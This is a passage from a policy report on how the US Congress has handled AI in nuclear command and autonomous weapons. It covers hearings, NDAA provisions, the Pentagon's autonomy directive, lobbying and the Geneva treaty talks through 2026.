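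The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) summarizes the "always/never dilemma" that political scientist Peter Feaver described to the committee. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. Automation sharpens this dilemma. An automatic retaliation system would make it more certain that the United States could strike back after losing its leaders, but would also add a way to launch by mistake.

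The third witness was Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy. All three witnesses urged Congress to be careful about changing the procedures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Kehler warned that changes or conflicting signals could weaken deterrence and the confidence of the nuclear forces. Their advice deserves weight, but all three had studied or helped to run the existing system, and the committee heard no witness who wanted to replace it. The case against prompt launch entered the record through a Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet on nuclear close calls.

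Kehler's assurance is limited evidence for today's debate. He had left STRATCOM four years before giving it and said he no longer spoke for the command. The department has also begun replacing much of the system he described.

### Strategic Command on artificial intelligence

In written testimony to Congress in 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until that year, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would "maintain a human 'in the loop'", according to the Congressional Research Service.

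Cotton didn't specify which decisions he meant. Software that sorts maintenance data and software that judges whether missiles are on their way could both "accelerate" decisions, but they carry very different risks. His promise is also vaguer than the 2022 one, because a single person approving a machine's conclusion might satisfy it.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, testified in 2026. A Congressional Research Service paper on allies and nuclear deterrence quotes his testimony on speeding up new theater nuclear weapons, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. If Correll has made a public commitment on AI like Cotton's, it has received little attention.

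### Other hearings since 2023

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the subject dominated hearings on nuclear risk. The Congressional Research Service lists these:

- 10 December 2025: Senate Foreign Relations Committee, outside experts on "Arms Race 2.0"
- 3 February 2026: Senate Armed Services Committee, outside experts on strategic competition after New START
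- 24 March 2026: Senate Foreign Relations Committee, oversight
- 25 March 2026: House Foreign Affairs Committee, oversight
- 29 April 2026: House Foreign Affairs Committee, outside experts on threats to US security in space

None of these hearings was mainly about AI in nuclear command, although witnesses may have mentioned it. The hearings don't seem to have clarified what followed the 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents on human control, since the service still called the follow-up unclear in November.

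At an earlier hearing on military AI, in July 2023, Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the military could use AI in "every single domain" and that planners were already using it in exercises to help with key decisions, Johns reports in *Now that everyone uses artificial intelligence*. Wang's company sold AI services to the department, so members had reason to check his optimistic claims against independent evidence.

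### From testimony to bill text

Hearing testimony is hard to find in the bills. Selva's remark appears mainly in the research service's primer on emerging technologies, which, according to Army Recognition, cites it as an ethical objection from a senior leader. Representative Lieu and Senator Markey based the findings in their 2023 bill on nuclear launch on documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review and the department's law-of-war manual. Kehler's "nothing happens automatically" means much the same as "positive human actions" in the 2025 policy statement, but there is no sign that the drafters took the idea from him.

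The research papers match the legislation more closely, although this doesn't prove they influenced it. In April 2026 the service listed codifying the directive as an option, and in June Senators Coons and Reed introduced a bill that codified much of it. The service has long pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to non-weapon systems. The House Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 addresses that gap. It would require guidelines for AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including operational planning and the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

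Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said human planning staffs have built-in checks because many specialists take part, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

Committees sometimes legislate to get evidence they lack. The Senate committee's bill includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for a Pentagon study of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. The results could help show whether operators who rely on software can still recognize its mistakes. Under a provision in the House committee's draft, Congress would be told about changes resulting from the administration's internal nuclear strategy review (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (2026)).

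### Questions without a public answer

No witness appears to have said publicly whether the United States has a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision. No one has explained which parts of nuclear warning and planning use AI today, or whether an officer must check the software's conclusion before it reaches the president. In the NDAA for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear safety, partly to prevent unauthorized or inadvertent use. The Congressional Research Service mentions the review but not its results.

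There is also little public evidence about how often people and machines make mistakes in combat. Slotkin's waiver and the Coons-Reed exception for unsupervised weapons both depend on comparing the two error rates. If Congress enacted either, the department would both supply the figures and evaluate them.

Committees could ask some of these questions at confirmation hearings. Under the 2023 directive, whoever holds Selva's old post is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, so senators could ask the next nominee what evidence he would require before approving one that targets people. They would probably get fuller answers about nuclear command behind closed doors. Kehler told the senators in 2017 that he was limited in what he could say because some of the country's most closely guarded secrets concern nuclear plans and procedures. Members can use answers from a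 classified briefing to draft a law, but they can't cite them in public to win votes for it.

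## Why Congress has mostly avoided binding limits on autonomous weapons

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a floor vote on a binding limit on autonomous weapons. The stand-alone bills have stayed in committee, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its 2027 rules in closed sessions, so members have seldom had to say publicly why they oppose a limit. The usual explanations come from officials, advocates and a few members, and are best tested against votes on related subjects and the history of the bills.

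### The Pentagon already has a policy

The executive branch has long argued that Directive 3000.09 serves the purpose a law would. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks in Geneva, US officials presented the directive as the safeguard against unintended attacks and reasoned that "weapons that do what commanders and operators intend" help them follow the law of war. This reasoning holds for malfunctions, but a reliable weapon can still do great harm if a commander sends it to the wrong place.

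For more than a decade Congress seemed to accept the argument. It passed no law about the directive until the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, which only required the department to tell the committees about changes to it. The NDAA for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others require the department to write its own standards, for example through a steering committee on advanced AI. Congress was therefore still trusting the department to set the limits.

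The explanation works less well for 2026. President Trump's order to rewrite the directive within 90 days showed how quickly the policy could change. The House bill for 2027 would direct the department to review its policies on autonomous weapons and AI targeting (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*), and the Senate committee's bill would put the review of weapons into law. The senators kept the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", so they apparently trusted the policy but had come to doubt that it would last.

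The argument would also apply to nuclear launch, but Congress enacted a statement on human control of launch in 2024 even though the Biden administration had a policy on it.

### Nobody agrees on what to ban

A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that governments still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The United States had tried to avoid a fight over definitions since 2017, when its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed that the experts in Geneva identify characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition.

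But Congress has had a usable definition since 2012, in the Pentagon's directive, and the annual reports it requires on autonomous weapons depend on that directive. The UN expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, has also moved closer to agreeing on a definition. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The agreement is provisional because the group treats nothing as settled until everything is.

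Both definitions seem to cover the Navy's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which hardly anyone wants to ban, so writing the exceptions is the harder task. Senator Gillibrand's bill, for example, accidentally included a limit on Javelin missiles. A rule requiring human judgment over all uses of force needs far fewer exceptions. Trouble with definitions helps explain why the Senate committee chose oversight over a ban, but not why Congress waited until 2026 to consider oversight.

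A related objection is that Congress isn't ready. When a House committee rejected an amendment about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an opponent said, "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body," according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. But Congress has passed nearly two dozen AI provisions in a single defense act, which suggests it is more prepared than the opponent claimed.

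### China and Russia would gain

Fear of falling behind is the most common reason members give for buying drones quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its 2027 defense bill by citing "the threat posed by increasingly aligned adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complains that the Defense Department buys new technology too slowly. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he wasn't speaking about autonomous weapons in particular.

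A US law would bind only US forces. If American drones had to stop attacking when they lost their radio link, an enemy could jam them while its own drones kept attacking. This is a serious argument against some limits, especially a rule that an operator must approve every target.

This argument is less persuasive against a treaty, which would bind the other side as well. At the November talks in Geneva, China, Iran, Ukraine and the European and NATO states all said they supported, or were ready to support, a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Ukraine's support is more significant than China's, because Ukraine fights Russia with drones every day and would suffer first if binding rules favored Moscow. China would give up little, since it has in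 the past defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly, as lethal systems that nobody can stop once they start, that most Chinese drone programs would be unaffected. Russia opposes a binding treaty, and inspectors would have trouble checking what software a drone runs.

In 1985 Congress limited a weapon without giving a rival a permanent advantage by barring anti-satellite tests unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. None of the 2026 bills appears to include a similar provision that would lift a limit if China fielded the same kind of weapon. The Senate committee instead urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy in the same bill that requires human judgment. Competition with China explains why members won't ban autonomous weapons, but it evidently doesn't prevent them from setting conditions.

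### Members defer to commanders and know too little

Members of Congress rarely say they are deferring to the military, but the people who lobby them expect deference. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation assured the armed services committees that its proposal was not meant "to take away from a commander's authority to fight as the mission demands" (ARI, 2026).

Congress overrules the Pentagon fairly often, but members are more willing to tell it which aircraft to keep than how to fight. The House committee's defense bill for 2026 barred the Air Force from retiring more A-10 attack planes that year, Breaking Defense reported. Field reads both chambers' 2027 bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set goals.

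Congress's deference to the military should have made a law on human control easier to pass, though. General Selva told senators in 2017 that he opposed putting robots in charge of killing. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, said the military and the public share a perception "that there ought to be human oversight of these capabilities", according to Small Wars Journal. Officers who object tend to object to rigid rules about when a person must act, as the retired general Eric Wesley did in criticizing the House bill.

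Secrecy is a better explanation than deference. A member who doesn't know whether the United States has a weapon that chooses its own targets can't tell what the country would give up under a ban. The annual reports on approvals go to the defense committees, so most members never see them.

Congress may soon find it harder to get information. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, by Banner and Backbone, reports that on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and that they may have to withhold information the White House considers privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts. The White House says the order protects executive privilege, while Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, calls it "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". Drone makers and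 software suppliers are among the few outside the department who know how often target recognition fails, so the order could cut off one of the committees' best sources.

Still, the Senate committee acted in June 2026 with no public sign that it knew much more than it had in earlier years. A detailed ban is risky when members don't know which weapons exist, but they can still require tests, records and a human decision.

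### The NDAA needs votes from both parties

Proposals on autonomous weapons are almost always part of the NDAA, so they have to get through a process that rewards agreement. The House Armed Services Committee approved its 2026 bill by 55 votes to 2 after Republicans defeated a number of Democratic amendments, Breaking Defense reported. Sara Jacobs, who later co-sponsored the House bill on autonomous weapons, cast one of the two votes against. The committee approved the next year's bill by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk.

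At the House Armed Services Committee's June 2026 markup, Democrats who forced recorded votes mostly lost by a few votes. The committee's tally shows one Democratic amendment after another failing with 24 to 27 votes in favor. ArcaMax reported that a Jacobs amendment to bar the use of force in or against Mexico without congressional approval failed by 25 to 31. But a package of nuclear amendments passed by voice vote, Salem (2026) reports in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others*. Salem counts around 900 amendments that day, or less than a minute each over the 14-hour markup, so the committee had to settle most of them in advance and pass them in packages. An unfamiliar limit on weapons, with technical definitions and many exceptions, does badly in such conditions.

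ARI argues that human control of lethal decisions "is not a partisan position", and the Republican majority's acceptance of the Coons-Reed text in the Senate committee supports that claim. But the text was fairly mild. It rests on a standard the Pentagon already uses, and the Arms Control Association notes that it gives less specific protection against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee met in private, so there is no public record of why Republicans agreed. They may have wanted the text or thought it would change little.

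The Senate's binding rules on autonomous weapons may not become law, because they are in only one chamber's bill. Even the provisions giving the military more freedom to repair its own equipment, which are in both bills, are uncertain. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has cast doubt on whether major repair reforms will survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

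A Democratic Congress could write a stricter bill next year, but enacting it would take either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, counting allied independents, by 12 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). An override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

This is the best-supported explanation for the weak language, but it leaves open why a member would dislike a stricter limit.

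### Contractors and jobs

Companies can get a clause removed from the NDAA. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying campaign that got Congress to drop a measure giving US companies priority over Chinese buyers of its AI chips, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained to Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December that the company had "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill". Eastland notes that the White House and other parts of the administration typically push for last changes when the chambers reconcile their bills. The autonomy rules had reached that stage in early December. Lobbying doesn't always work, though, as three tougher chip measures have come through the same stage this year almost unchanged.

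There is little public evidence of similar lobbying over autonomous weapons. No large contractor appears to have campaigned openly against the Senate's human-judgment language. Field reports that industry groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association focused on another clause of the Senate bill, which would limit share buybacks and dividends. Contractors might be lobbying privately, or relying on the Pentagon to make their case for them.

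Suppliers of AI models have asked for rules. OpenAI forbids the military to use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company hasn't clearly said which uses it means. It has a business reason to want a law, because a rule that applied to everyone would spare it the kind of fight Anthropic had over contract terms. Companies that build armed drones have the opposite interest, because the military wants weapons that work when the enemy jams the radio.

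Home-state jobs have more visible effects on what Congress buys than on the rules for using it. The 2027 bills would require companies to build some uncrewed vessels entirely in the United States and would keep certain foreign parts out of drones, but neither provision affects who chooses a target. Gillibrand's ban could close a factory, but requiring a person to exercise judgment wouldn't. Jobs are likely to become a more important explanation as drone budgets grow and more districts depend on that spending.

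### Why a nuclear launch ban is easier

Members have agreed more readily on nuclear launch than on conventional weapons, and the table shows some of the practical differences.

| | AI launching nuclear weapons | Autonomous conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides today | The president | Commanders and operators at many levels |
| Known US systems a broad ban would hit | None | Phalanx and some other defenses |
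| Time for a human decision | Minutes, or longer if the president waits | Sometimes seconds |
| What the military says it wants | A human in the loop | More autonomy, partly to resist jamming |
| Exceptions the law would need | Few, if it covers only the launch decision | Many, for missile defense and similar uses |
| Business at stake | Little or none | Drone and software contracts |

A ban on autonomous nuclear launch takes nothing away from anyone with a say in the law, since the president keeps his authority, commanders keep their procedures and no company loses an order. The argument about China is also weaker here, because an automatic launcher would give the United States little advantage as long as enough submarines survived an attack. Even Wesley and Poynton, who oppose strict rules for conventional weapons, want an absolute ban on autonomous nuclear launch.

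The Senate committee's bill would forbid without exception the use of AI in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would forbid autonomous lethal force only when used without "appropriate" human judgment.

The scale of a nuclear war is the other obvious reason for the agreement, but it can't be the only one. An AI system that wrongly told the president that missiles were on their way could cause the same war, yet negotiators removed the word "informing", which would have covered such advice, from the 2024 policy statement. The Senate committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Agreement has tended to stop at limits on things the department might want to do. Even on launch, Congress has so far enacted only the policy statement, and the 2023 funding ban never got a vote despite having Republican co-sponsors.

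### The campaign for a human decision

ARI and two other groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, sent their letter to the leaders of both armed services committees on 3 June, the day before the House committee's markup. They asked Congress to require, at a minimum, that a human operator decide to engage each target, with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment. They warned against operators rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations.

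The House committee didn't adopt the proposal. A week later the Senate committee approved its own rules. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* welcomed them, but they don't require an operator to approve each target. The letter probably came too late to influence these rules much, since Coons and Reed introduced their text five days after it. In October *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also called for safeguards in the 2027 act.

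Public opinion seems to be on the campaigners' side. ARI, an advocacy group, says the national poll it commissioned this year found overwhelming concern about autonomous weapons without human oversight. But worried voters may still care much more about prices or the war with Iran when they vote, so members have little reason to fear losing a seat over Directive 3000.09.

Vice President Vance may have helped more. In his Air Force Academy speech on 28 May, he presented human control of life-and-death decisions as necessary to "live up to the moral values of our ancestors". This made support for human judgment safer for Republicans, since a senator who accepted a Democratic text two weeks later could cite him. However, no Republican on the committee appears to have given this as a reason. The speech also did not commit the administration to any particular rule, and eight days later Trump issued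 a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive and called for removing barriers to rapid deployment.

Religious leaders make a moral argument that doesn't depend on error rates. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to act before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to an Associated Press report carried in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. On this view, using a drone without a human decision would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Congress has mostly debated reliability, accountability and speed, and the Coons-Reed exception for unsupervised weapons that prove "safer and more reliable" directly contradicts the popes' view. Faith groups have been more visible in the international campaign than on Capitol Hill,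 and it is hard to trace any clause in the 2026 bills to them.

### Washington's position in Geneva

The United States has resisted binding international rules on autonomous weapons since before the present administration took office. International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In a 2017 paper on the Department of Defense's website, US officials called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. The Biden administration proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021), and in 2023 it still thought it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty.

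By 2026, however, most governments favored binding limits. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to lead the conference's work on the treaty, proposed 2028.

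The US delegation had worked to weaken the text before the November conference. In early September, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition put even a non-binding document in doubt. According to the RBC-Ukraine news report *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. In July, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Barrett had proposed a similar check for US forces.

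Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States, in a working paper of 4 November, proposed five more years of expert talks toward a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified it and countries that did not. It also said that autonomy used well can reduce the risk to civilians, and that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

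The point about speed doesn't fit well with a request for five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can agree on treaties in 15 months. The worry about separate regimes is fair but applies to voluntary rules too, since some armies would follow them and others would not. The claim about civilians is the strongest of the three, because some autonomous weapons may well be more precise than the alternatives. But the public has no test results to check it against. The Pentagon could release some to persuade skeptics.

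The conference ended on 21 November. Its 128 member countries, which decide by consensus, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 that may not be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled the talks, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided committing to binding rules. US officials said Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at a recent summit.

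The Senate committee's bill is consistent with the US position in Geneva. American diplomats object to a treaty, while the bill would bind only the US military and uses a phrase they defend abroad. But if Congress enacted it, the administration would find it harder to argue that binding rules are premature, because US forces would already be following binding rules of their own.

Congress has largely left the US negotiating position to the executive branch, and it will probably keep doing so until there is a treaty text to consider. If the talks produced a treaty, the president would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify it. That would require considerably more Republican support than the autonomy rules needed to get through the Senate Armed Services Committee.
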